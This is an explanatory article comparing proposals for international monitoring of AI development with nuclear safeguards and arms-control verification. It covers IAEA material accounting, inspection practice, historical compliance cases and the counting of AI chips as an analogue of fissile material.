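# International monitoring and control of AI compared with nuclear arms control

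## Background: nuclear control, AI development and the comparison between them

Under international control of artificial intelligence (AI), states would agree to limit the most advanced AI systems, or at least to let one another monitor their development. As of December 2026, no treaty requires either. Many proposals for such a treaty borrow from nuclear arms control, where rival governments have spent some eighty years learning which promises they can check. Advocates propose an AI inspectorate and declared facilities and thresholds, and they compare computer chips to uranium. How well these ideas apply to AI depends on how nuclear control works and how companies build AI systems.

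### Two kinds of nuclear verification

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material: plutonium or highly enriched uranium that can sustain the chain reaction. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, describe the two routes to it, the enrichment of uranium in centrifuges and the reprocessing of spent reactor fuel to extract plutonium, and note that few states have had the means to do either on an industrial scale. Governments could not count on keeping the physics secret, so they set out to control the material. Nuclear technology is dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and military uses: the industry that fuels power stations can also supply a bomb programme. (In writing on AI the word also covers harmless and harmful uses more generally.)

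Arms control means limits that states agree to place on weapons, or on activities that lead to weapons. Monitoring means collecting information about what a party does. Verification means using that information and other evidence to judge whether the party complies with a rule. For example, a plant may be monitored by cameras in a storage hall, and officials verify compliance when they compare the pictures with the plant's accounts to judge whether anything is missing.

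*Trust, but P(verify)*, a 2026 essay by Ankit Panda and James McKeon, distinguishes two major forms of nuclear verification and observes that AI thinkers often move freely between them. One form takes place inside states. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body in Vienna, uses accounting and inspections, known as safeguards, to check that civilian nuclear material is not diverted to weapons. Their formal aim, as the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor puts it in *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*, is "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities". A significant quantity is the IAEA's approximate figure for how much nuclear material might be enough to make a bomb. Detection has to be timely because a state might attempt breakout, a dash from permitted activity to a forbidden capability before others can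 respond. Inspectors work mainly from what a state has declared to them. Undeclared activity is the harder problem, and in 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model protocol that gives inspectors wider access to undeclared locations. On 30 June 2025 the IAEA had safeguards agreements in force with 191 states.

The other form of verification is between states that have weapons and have agreed with each other to limit, reduce or stop testing them. It follows no general pattern. Panda and McKeon contrast the extremely intrusive inspections under the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces with the test-ban treaty's worldwide sensor network, which works entirely at a distance. States also rely on their own satellites, sensors and signals collection, known as national technical means, which need no help from the other side. Some arms control agreements let one party demand an inspection at short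 notice, called a challenge inspection, if it suspects another of a violation. In all these cases, the parties themselves decide whether what they observe is consistent with the agreement.

How much checking is enough is partly a political question. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes the talks on a complete nuclear test ban in early 1963, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Inspections mattered because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. But the two numbers were the governments' estimates of how much doubt they could accept, not figures from seismologists. The talks failed, and the treaty agreed later that year did not ban underground tests.

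The difference between the two forms matters for AI because the United States and China, the most important parties to any agreement, both have the technology and intend to keep it. Their relationship is roughly that of two nuclear-armed states. Yet many of the tools that writers on AI propose, such as an inspectorate and an inventory of sensitive inputs, come from safeguards, which exist mainly for countries that have renounced nuclear weapons.

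States set the terms of that renunciation in the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, signed on 1 July 1968 and published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). The treaty defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, namely the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other parties undertake not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. In return, they keep the right to civilian nuclear energy and to share in its equipment and know-how. The five nuclear-weapon states undertake not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help others make them, and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. In a background paper in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Panda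 credits much of the treaty's success to this exchange of non-proliferation, peaceful uses and disarmament. He adds that the exchange is under strain, and that a similar bargain over AI between the haves, near-havers and have-nots would be hard to find.

### How developers make and use an advanced AI model

An advanced AI model, such as those behind chatbots and coding agents, consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that uses them. Training creates or changes the weights. A developer starts with random weights and feeds in text or other data. The program predicts the next piece, measures the error, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. It does this for trillions of pieces of text. In further rounds of training, the model attempts tasks and the training software reinforces whatever led to good answers.

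Compute is the processing power that AI development requires. Engineers measure it in arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) or in AI chips, which are processors specialised for the work. Because each generation of chips is faster than the last, analysts convert capacity into the equivalent number of one common chip, the H100 made by the American company Nvidia.

A rough calculation shows why training the most advanced AI models takes thousands of chips. The leading companies have carried out training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. An H100 chip can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the arithmetic usual for training, and in a large run developers get perhaps 40 per cent of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴. At that rate, a single chip would need 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds, close to 8,000 years, to perform 10²⁶ operations. Finishing in a hundred days would take about 29,000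 chips. The model must also fit in the chips' memory. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills two terabytes, and an H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so just storing one copy for use takes 25 chips, and training takes several times more. The chips must exchange their results continually, so developers usually pack them close together in data centres, with very fast links between them.

Inference is running a finished model to produce answers or actions. One copy of a large model needs tens of chips, and a small model may need only one, but a company with hundreds of millions of users runs so many copies that inference alone can fill whole data centres. The same chips do both training and inference. The two also overlap, because in the later rounds of training the model generates enormous numbers of trial answers, which is itself inference.

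Training produces a file of model weights. A two-terabyte file fits on a pocket-sized drive, and anyone who obtains the weights can copy them at almost no cost, without repeating the training. Some developers publish their weights for download. Klyman and Piliero write that once weights are published, very little can prevent the model's spread, and users can cheaply remove its guardrails by fine-tuning, a short course of additional training. By contrast, a state that gives away a kilogram of plutonium has a kilogram less. Controlling chips can therefore slow the development of new models and restrict the large-scale running of existing ones, but it cannot recover weights that have already spread.

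Daley gives a deliberately demanding example of a compute threshold, an amount of computation above which a rule applies. In it, the United States and China agree that any training run above the threshold on covered chips must be declared in advance, and they prohibit undeclared or unmonitored runs of that size. National law requires laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly governed secretariat compares reports of chip use with chip inventories and other monitoring, and asks for access when it finds a mismatch. The agreement gives each country warning of what the other is doing without requiring either to stop at any level of capability. The inventories resemble safeguards and the bargain between two rivals resembles arms control, so the example shows that a designer can deliberately combine the two. Daley says the arrangement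 depends on both governments valuing the warning. A country that expected a lead in AI to bring a lasting monopoly would have little reason to give its rival that warning.

### From an "IAEA for AI" to the debate of 2026

People compared AI with nuclear technology well before chatbots. In 2019 Bill Gates called both promising and dangerous, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. The idea of an international AI authority modelled on nuclear control owes most to OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, a short text published on 22 May 2023 by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then leaders of the company. They used "superintelligence" to mean future systems far more capable than human-level general AI. They wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for efforts above a threshold of capability or of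 resources such as compute. The authority would inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and restrict deployment and levels of security. They thought tracking compute and energy use might make this practicable. Models below the threshold would be exempt from these rules.

The comparison with the IAEA was loose from the start. The agency's inspectors verify that material stays in peaceful use, but they do not decide how far a country may deploy its reactors. The body that Altman and his colleagues described would have been both an inspectorate and a licensing regulator. They also suggested an agreed limit, backed by the new organisation, on how fast frontier capability may grow each year, which is the kind of limit found in arms control. The 2023 proposal therefore already contained the mixture that Panda and McKeon object to.

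UN Secretary-General António Guterres also proposed an equivalent of the IAEA for AI, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, cited the agency as an example to follow. Meanwhile, American officials were drawing almost the opposite lesson from nuclear history. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, cites a congressional advisory commission that in 2024 recommended a programme like the wartime bomb project to race to advanced AI, and an energy secretary who in February 2025 called the race "Manhattan Project 2". By her account, the nuclear comparison has prevailed over at least fifty others. It has been used both by those who want to restrain AI and by those who want to reach advanced AI first.

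Many nuclear policy specialists joined the debate over the nuclear analogy in 2026. More than 60 people from government, industry and research met in Washington in February, and the Federation of American Scientists summed up their view of the analogy as "informative and incomplete". They doubted that AI could have a full equivalent of the nuclear non-proliferation system. In October, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argued in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI domestically is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks.

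The companies have also turned to other institutional models. AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces that project to a proposal by Hassabis. The body is modelled on the self-regulatory authority that oversees American brokers. *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI called for a US-led coalition on AI standards later in September, while Washington was making tentative approaches to China. Two days later, Altman addressed the UN Security Council. According to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026), he asked for international standards, prompt reporting of incidents and secure channels for sharing them, much less than the inspectorate proposed in 2023. The day before, President Donald Trump had told the UN that the United States "rejects" a global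 attempt to regulate AI.

### Hatz's review of the research

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Sophia Hatz, 2025) is the fullest survey of how scholars have used the comparison. Hatz searched two citation databases, a preprint server and the web for works in English, then added others from their reference lists. She kept the 43 that deal mainly with AI risks or governance and explicitly draw lessons from the nuclear field.

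Comparisons between AI and nuclear technology fall into four problem areas. Researchers on the early development of transformative technologies study the years around 1945, including what scientists' secrecy achieved and the failure of the Baruch Plan, an American proposal to put all dangerous nuclear activity under an international body. Researchers on international security and strategy adapt concepts such as deterrence; in one version, rivals hold back from a bid for AI dominance because each could sabotage the other's infrastructure. Writers on international institutions and agreements often discuss the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model, usually with reservations, and treat verification as the main difficulty. Writers on domestic safety regulation study nuclear power, including its regulators, its liability law and its practice of reporting accidents and near misses.

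Hatz's central finding is that scholars can learn from comparing AI with nuclear technology even if the two are not much alike. They take concepts from nuclear history that are precise enough to describe where AI competition differs. They also find warnings there. The Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as a way to cement American dominance, so a proposal that locks in one country's lead in AI is likely to be received similarly. And because statesmen once seriously discussed international ownership of atomic energy, scholars can discuss equally drastic ideas for AI. The differences can also be instructive. In one of Hatz's examples, Girish Sastry and colleagues borrow the logic of controlling a scarce input, but point out that chips, unlike uranium, emit no detectable radiation and that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

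Her selection rules favour this conclusion somewhat. She excluded works that don't engage sufficiently with a nuclear case or theory, and works that make no recommendation for AI. A scholar who thinks nuclear history is irrelevant is unlikely to write a paper that meets both requirements. The 43 works are good evidence of what careful users get from the comparison, but weaker evidence of its effect in speeches and headlines, where hardly anyone examines a case in detail.

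If the comparison is useful for its differences, three questions cover most of them. Can inspectors, satellites and technical records track chips, data centres and training runs as closely as safeguards have tracked fissile material? What changes when the controlled technology is general-purpose, used throughout the economy like electricity or computing, and mostly for lawful purposes? And how do divided politics and fast-moving information affect the decisions that verification is supposed to inform? This last question concerns decision stability, meaning how well decisions about compliance, withdrawal and response withstand pressure without hasty reversal or escalation. It may be the hardest of the three, since Panda and McKeon judge from the nuclear record that the main obstacles to robust verification have been more political, both at home and abroad, than technical.

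## How nuclear material and weapons are verified

Under safeguards on fissile material, inspectors compare what a state has declared with the material itself. When the United States and Russia limited their arsenals, they also declared their missiles and bombers, and each sent its own officers to check the other's declarations. The most serious failures of nuclear verification have involved undeclared facilities.

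### Declaring and measuring nuclear material

A state without nuclear weapons that joins the NPT signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Under the timetable in the 2022 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary, the state reports all the nuclear material under safeguards within thirty days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. It also describes the layout of each plant, and inspectors check the description against the building. For accounting, a plant consists of one or more "material balance areas". The operator records all nuclear material that enters or leaves each area, and the government reports the changes to the IAEA within thirty days of the end of the month in which they occur.

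Even a dishonest declaration is useful to inspectors. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points out that it forces a state to tell detailed lies, which are easier to disprove than vague ones. Syria, for instance, told the IAEA that it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield hospital radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping papers listed the purpose as acid filtration.

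The IAEA bases its detection targets on the material and time needed to make a bomb. A significant quantity is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 (the isotope that sustains the chain reaction) in highly enriched uranium. These amounts allow for losses in manufacture. Detection deadlines depend on how long a state would need to turn each material into metal bomb parts, assuming it has already built the workshops and tested everything else. The quantities and conversion times in the table come from the IAEA's 2022 glossary, and the timeliness goals come from the 2001 edition.

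| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make metal bomb parts | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
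| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The IAEA can set longer detection goals where it has concluded that a state has no undeclared nuclear material. For plutonium metal, the one-month goal is already three or four times the assumed time needed to convert the metal into weapon components.

Critics also think the IAEA's significant quantities are too high. NPEC's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* cites estimates by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, of the material needed for a 20-kiloton bomb. A builder with little technical skill would need 6 kilograms of plutonium or 16 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, while a highly skilled one would need 3 kilograms of plutonium or 5 kilograms of the enriched uranium. These estimates seem to cover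 only the material in the finished weapon, without the manufacturing losses that the IAEA includes, so they are not quite comparable with the IAEA's figures. Still, a skilled state could probably build a bomb with well under one significant quantity.

How inspectors check a stock depends on its form. They can count fuel assemblies, and if one is missing there is something to investigate. Powders, liquids and gases are harder. Operators and inspectors weigh them, send samples to laboratories, and use detectors that pick up the neutrons and gamma rays coming from the material. Usually once a year, the operator takes stock of everything in the area and closes the balance:

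material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Receipts here include every increase, such as plutonium made in a reactor, and shipments include every decrease, such as measured waste and radioactive decay. If an area starts the year with 500 kilograms, receives 300 and ships 290, the books should show 510 kilograms. If the operator finds only 507, three kilograms are unaccounted for. This difference should be zero for countable items, but it is almost never zero for powders or liquids, because no measurement is exact and some material sticks to pipes and filters.

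Inspectors make their own measurements on a random sample of containers. The IAEA's formula for the sample size is n = N(1 − β^(1/D)), where N is the number of containers, D is the number a thief would have to empty to collect a significant quantity, and β is the accepted chance of missing all of those. In a store of 200 cans, each with 2 kilograms of plutonium, a thief who wants 8 kilograms must empty four. Inspectors who accept a 10 per cent chance of missing all four have to check 88 cans. If the thief instead removes 200 grams from each of 40 cans, checking 12 is enough to find a short one, but only with an instrument that can detect a 10 per cent shortage. Inspectors therefore make quick, rough measurements of many containers and precise ones of a few.

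### How much plutonium can go missing unnoticed

The 2022 glossary gives an uncertainty of 1 per cent for closing the material balance at a reprocessing plant. For a plant that handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, the standard error of the material unaccounted for is therefore 80 kilograms. Even if nobody takes any plutonium, the balance will be off by more than 80 kilograms about one year in three.

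Inspectors have to decide how large a shortfall should raise an alarm. To keep false alarms to 5 per cent, they must set the threshold at 1.645 standard errors, about 132 kilograms. Because measurement error can make a real loss look smaller than it is, a loss must exceed the threshold by another 1.645 standard errors to have a 95 per cent chance of raising the alarm. The smallest loss that inspectors can detect with this confidence is therefore 3.29 × 80 kilograms, about 263 kilograms or 33 significant quantities. If someone took just 8 kilograms, the chance of an alarm would be about 6 per cent, compared with 5 per cent when nothing is missing.

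*Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) uses the same formula to revisit a calculation published in 1990 by Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Miller calculated a limit of 246 kilograms for Japan's large reprocessing plant at Rokkasho. The IAEA once officially called this limit the "accountancy verification goal", but later dropped the name. Lyman suspects that dropping it hid an embarrassing number.

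The smallest loss that can be reliably detected is hard to reduce. A stricter limit on false alarms raises it, to about 318 kilograms at the 1 per cent limit that the 2022 glossary gives as an example. Closing the balance every month, with the same percentage error, would lower it to about 22 kilograms a month, but that is still nearly three significant quantities, and the operator would have to take stock of the whole plant twelve times a year. Detecting a loss of 8 kilograms from the annual balance would require an uncertainty of about 0.03 per cent. The best value in the IAEA's list is 0.2 per cent, for uranium enrichment plants.

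Real plants have had discrepancies of this size. At a plutonium fuel factory in Tokaimura, Japan, which opened in 1988, powder built up inside the sealed work boxes, and by 1994 the accounts were 69 kilograms short. The operator's instrument for measuring the powder in place had an error of about 15 per cent, which amounted to more than a significant quantity. The IAEA wanted the boxes cut open. The operator resisted until an outside group made the dispute public, then spent 100 million dollars on cleaning and new equipment, and in November 1996 announced that the gap was below 10 kilograms. At Sellafield in England, a broken pipe had been leaking for about eight months when safeguards staff noticed an anomaly in March 2005. The leaked solution contained some 190 kilograms of plutonium.

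Lyman, who works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, is a critic of the plutonium industry, and no one showed that plutonium had been stolen in any of his cases. But the goal was to have answers within one month, and they came months or years late. At Tokaimura, inspectors could not use the measurements they had to rule out a theft.

### Seals, cameras and inspectors

Since the accounts cannot reveal the loss of one bomb's worth of plutonium at a large plant, inspectors also check whether anything has been moved. They can seal a container after measuring its contents. One type of seal has a loop of optical fibre and a battery-powered circuit that logs every opening. If the seal is intact at the next visit, inspectors don't need to measure the contents again. Cameras serve the same purpose in storage halls and spent-fuel ponds. If a seal is broken or there is a gap in the pictures, inspectors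 measure again, because neither proves that material has gone.

Inspectors cannot seal nuclear material while it is flowing through a plant as a liquid, so they monitor the exits with radiation detectors. This is one reason they check the plant's layout during construction, when a hidden exit would be easiest to find. At the largest plutonium plants, inspectors may be present continuously. Someone who diverted 8 kilograms of plutonium might well hide the loss within the measurement error of the plant's accounts, but would still have to get the material past the detectors. The error in the accounts can be calculated, but the probability of catching such a person is hard to estimate, so confidence that nothing has been diverted from a large plant depends partly on judgement.

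Inspectors also try to make their visits unpredictable. They give at least 24 hours' notice of a routine visit to a plant with plutonium or with uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and a week elsewhere, but they may make some visits with no notice. At fuel factories, operators can send daily figures to a secure electronic mailbox. Inspectors then arrive at short notice on a random date, when it is too late to change the figures. They sometimes visit several plants at once, so that a state cannot move the same material from one to the next and have it counted twice.

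The IAEA evaluates each state as a whole about once a year. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how analysts compare what the state reports, what inspectors find, and other information, including news, scientific papers and tips from other governments. An internal database collects published material twice a day, and analysts discard what is irrelevant.

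The wording of the IAEA's conclusion about a state depends on that state's legal obligations. For 2021, according to Hiroshima for Peace, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities in 72 countries. It was still evaluating whether another 60 had anything undeclared. For 45 countries that had not accepted its wider powers, it concluded only that declared material remained in peaceful activities. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA's conclusion about the five nuclear-weapon states covers only selected facilities, from which those states may withdraw material. The agency has never audited the whole nuclear industry of either the United States or China.

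### Counting missiles and detecting tests

American and Soviet negotiators mainly limited missiles and bombers, which are much easier to observe than warheads. The two sides verified their first agreements, in 1972, entirely by national technical means, such as satellites that photographed missile silos and radars that followed test flights. The Soviet government had refused inspections for fear of espionage. In the same agreements, each side promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means or deliberately hide weapons from them. Later treaties repeated the promise, which rules out, for example, jamming satellites or putting nets over mobile missiles.

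From 1987 the two governments added inspections. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of that year banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. START, signed in 1991, and New START, in force from 2011 to February 2026, reduced long-range weapons. Under all three treaties, each side told the other how many of these weapons it had at each base and of which types, and kept the data up to date. Inspectors checked the data at declared bases, mostly by counting and with tape measures. The quota was 10 to 28 inspections a year, depending on the treaty. Serial numbers on some missiles made substitution harder. Baker explains that if Russia reported only a national total, the Americans would have to know about many bases to disprove it, but a single visit could expose a false report if Russia gave a number for each base.

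The treaties also needed rules for counting warheads, because one missile can carry several. START assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, regardless of how many a particular missile carried. Inspectors therefore did not have to establish every missile's load, but the rules were complicated and the totals could differ from the real ones. Under New START, inspectors chose a missile and counted its warheads, which were covered to hide their design. Data from test flights helped show how many warheads a new type of missile could release, so START banned encrypting this data except on a small number of flights a year.

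Under START, either side could disperse its nuclear forces in a crisis to protect them, and suspend almost all verification while it did so. Neither government was willing to give up that option, even though using it would halt most verification when suspicion was greatest.

A ban on a whole class of missile raised a further problem, because a factory could build banned missiles alongside permitted ones. A plant at Votkinsk in Russia that had assembled the banned SS-20 went on making the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile with a similar first stage. Up to thirty American monitors lived beside the plant from 1988, while Soviet monitors watched a factory at Magna, Utah. The monitors stayed outside the factories. A fence with sensors or cameras surrounded each site, and anything large enough to hold a banned missile had to leave through a designated gate with advance notice. There the monitors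 looked at it, measured or weighed it, and X-rayed it if necessary. New START had no such arrangement, reportedly because negotiators thought it expensive and not very useful.

Nuclear tests can be detected from much further away. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has not entered into force, because some of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so, but governments built its monitoring network anyway. About 300 stations record vibrations in the ground, sound waves in the oceans, very low-frequency sound in the atmosphere, and radioactive particles and gases in the air. Analysts locate an explosion by comparing when the waves reached different stations, and trace airborne particles back towards their source by running a model of the winds backwards. Radioactive traces also help distinguish explosions from earthquakes, a problem that troubled negotiators in 1963. If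 the treaty enters into force, members will also be able to demand an inspection on the ground, provided that 30 of the 51 members of its executive council agree.

Verification costs little compared with military spending. Baker puts the IAEA's verification budget at about 150 million dollars in 2022 and the test-ban organisation's at about 100 million in 2020.

### The record before and after Iraq

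Baker found in 2023 that the strongest widely used verification system for each kind of agreement had no known major failure: IAEA safeguards with the powers added in the 1990s, the inspections under the INF and START treaties, and the test-ban network. No state has acquired nuclear weapons while a party to the NPT, although seven non-nuclear states are thought to have tried.

The finding is encouraging, but few governments have seriously tried to evade these systems. The network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests, but North Korea announced them and was not trying to hide them. Neither Washington nor Moscow appears ever to have tried to keep a strategic arsenal far above the limits. The one allegation of serious secret cheating under the INF and START treaties came in 2014, when the United States accused Russia of developing and flight-testing a missile that the INF Treaty banned.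 The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, and the evidence seems to have come mainly from American national technical means, which Baker tentatively judges to have been adequate.

An undiscovered violation would not appear in any such record. Baker replies that states usually want others to know about their nuclear weapons, since a secret weapon neither deters nor impresses, and that new leaders often reveal what their predecessors hid. This is a fair argument about finished arsenals, but it applies less well to programmes that stopped halfway.

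In 1991, after the Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had come close to building a bomb despite the older safeguards. Part of the programme had operated in buildings next to the declared facilities they had been visiting, where the comprehensive agreements gave them little power to look. According to Baker, the negotiators of those agreements around 1970 had assumed that intelligence agencies would find and report secret plants, that few states could build a complete fuel cycle, and that governments would never accept more intrusive inspections. The first assumption proved false in Iraq, and the others became outdated. Iran, Libya and Syria also built secret facilities that these safeguards missed.

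Yet Baker knows of no state that tried to divert a significant quantity from a declared plant under comprehensive safeguards. The accounting may have deterred states, or a secret site may have been easier. Either way, governments that wanted a bomb avoided the declared plants, so the large error in a plant's plutonium balance may have mattered less in practice than its size suggests. Most of the very large plutonium plants were also in countries, such as Japan, that were not trying to build a bomb.

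North Korea shows a different limit, which is that detecting a violation may not stop it. In 1992, soon after the country's safeguards agreement took effect, inspectors found that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. Years of diplomacy did not stop the programme. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

After Iraq, the IAEA began to use powers it had neglected, such as demanding design information earlier. In 1993 it started a programme to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct, and this led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that accepts the protocol also reports its uranium mines, its factories for centrifuges and other nuclear equipment, research that uses no nuclear material, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice, or at two hours'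 notice if they are already inspecting the same site. They can also ask to take environmental samples almost anywhere in the country. If the state cannot provide access, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them in another way.

Environmental sampling is the most powerful of these tools. An inspector wipes a surface with a clean cloth, and a laboratory looks for particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across. The mix of isotopes in a single particle can show whether someone enriched the uranium, and how far. Ordinary businesses do not leave such particles, so a state has to explain them. In Iran, samples from three undeclared sites contained processed uranium that the government struggled to account for. Iran is the only known case in which a state under the protocol appeared to be pursuing a weapon. No state is known to have built a secret enrichment or reprocessing plant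 while the protocol applied to it, so the record shows no known failures but gives little evidence of how well the protocol works.

Inspectors still need to know where to take samples. Baker concludes that they depend mainly on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies, and that the IAEA has no comprehensive method of its own for finding secret plants. Air sampling is a possible method for finding reprocessing plants, because cutting up and dissolving spent fuel releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas. The International Panel on Fissile Materials estimates that about 50 air samples a day, taken at random places, could show with 90 per cent certainty that there was no reprocessing in an area the size of China. The chance of detecting a small plant that separated one or two bombs' worth of plutonium a year would be only about half.

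*A performance estimate for the detection of undeclared nuclear-fuel reprocessing*, from Princeton University, uses air data from Tsukuba, Japan, to estimate how often sampling there would have detected work at the nearby Tokai reprocessing plant. The chance of detection was 10 per cent for continuous separation of 100 grams of plutonium a day, 50 per cent for 300 grams and 80 per cent for 900 grams. At 100 grams a day, separating 8 kilograms takes eighty days. The Additional Protocol allows sampling across a whole region only after the IAEA's board has approved the procedure.

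### The physical facts behind nuclear verification

All these methods rely on the physics of nuclear weapons. Weapon-usable uranium and plutonium are scarce, and Baker describes obtaining them as the hardest step in making a bomb. Inspectors can therefore monitor a few materials rather than most of the economy. The materials are also radioactive, so a detector at a gate can register them and a cloth can pick up traces of past work. Producing plutonium requires a reactor and a heavily shielded reprocessing plant, both of which are hard to hide. Long-range missiles are large, and their makers have to test them in flight.

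Production is also slow. Converting low-enriched uranium into bomb parts takes three to twelve months, and converting spent fuel takes one to three, so an inspector who comes every few months can still arrive in time.

Centrifuges have weakened some of these advantages. An enrichment plant can be much smaller than a reprocessing plant, and it releases no krypton. Its operators can also rearrange machines that make reactor fuel to make weapon-grade uranium instead. Critics cited by Baker think that faster enrichment has made the IAEA's timeliness goals obsolete. At declared centrifuge plants, the agency relies on short-notice access to the centrifuge halls to take samples and check whether anyone has changed the pipework.

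## Counting AI chips as fissile material is counted

Proposals for AI verification usually give chips the role that fissile material has in nuclear safeguards. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) compares the two production chains. Mills turn uranium ore into a concentrate called yellowcake, and enrichment plants turn that into low-enriched or highly enriched uranium. Factories turn raw materials into chips, and developers use the chips to train models of lower or higher capability. Both processes are long, difficult and expensive, so governments have several chances to monitor them.

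Chips are an inexact match for fissile material. Sastry and colleagues point out that a chip is more like a centrifuge than uranium, because it does the processing, and that a data centre is like an enrichment plant. The raw material is data and the product is a file of weights. Weighing the enriched uranium at a plant accounts for its dangerous product, but counting chips accounts only for the machines. A person with moderate skill can also use released weights without the compute needed to train them, whereas bomb designs are of little use without fissile material.

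### Suppliers and substitutes

AI chips are easier to control than most nuclear equipment in that they depend on fewer suppliers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to high-bandwidth memory, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make. By comparison, Sastry and colleagues cite a count of 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting countries coordinate their rules. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that so few factories make AI chips that states could monitor all new production, or halt it if monitoring failed.

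Chips, however, are much easier to replace than fissile material. A developer who cannot buy the best chips can combine a larger number of weaker ones, rent chips in another country, or find an algorithm that needs less compute. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, writing in AI Frontiers, conclude that AI has no input that suppliers can withhold from others as they can fissile material. They also expect Chinese companies to catch up with today's dominant suppliers eventually, so they think export controls can only gain time.

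Supplier concentration is only a partial answer, because it applies only to the best chips. Koopmanschap and Barten analyse only specialised AI chips and leave open whether someone could break an agreement with ordinary graphics cards and processors. If so, there would be far more items to track.

### Counting items instead of measuring bulk material

Inspectors can count chips as they count fuel assemblies, without the measurement error that can hide many kilograms of plutonium in a reprocessing plant's accounts. If the records list 100,000 chips and inspectors find 99,990, the operator has to explain why ten are missing.

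The IAEA's formula for sampling containers shows that inspectors might need to check only a small fraction of declared chips. Suppose an operator declares 100,000 chips but has secretly moved 10,000 of them elsewhere. Inspectors who accept a 10 per cent chance of overlooking the loss need to check only about two dozen positions, chosen at random. If 1,000 chips are missing, they need to check about 230.

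Counting the world's chips is much harder, because nobody has kept central records. Koopmanschap and Barten use the research group Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them, or 78 per cent, to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller known companies and unknown owners. These figures may be in H100-equivalents, a unit in which one newer chip counts as more than one.

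Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. The large data centres that Epoch AI has individually identified hold only 15 per cent of the total number of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could probably trace many of the remaining chips to an owner, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

Even national shares are uncertain. The 1.12 million chips attributed to China are less than 6 per cent of the world total. IAPS's *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, a think-tank analysis that also uses Epoch AI's data, gives China 15 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity and the United States about 75 per cent. The two estimates differ in date and coverage, but negotiators would need better numbers to agree on a starting inventory.

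### Misuse without removal

Someone who diverts plutonium has to take it out of the plant, past cameras and radiation detectors, but a chip can perform a forbidden training run without leaving the rack where it served customers the day before. An inspector who counted the chips afterwards would find every seal intact and no chips missing.

The run also leaves no residue, because a chip's working memory empties when the power goes off. Particles of enriched uranium, by contrast, can show what a plant did years earlier. The nearest nuclear parallel is a declared centrifuge plant whose operators switch from making reactor fuel to making weapon-grade uranium. They don't have to remove anything either, but their product remains in the plant for inspectors to sample.

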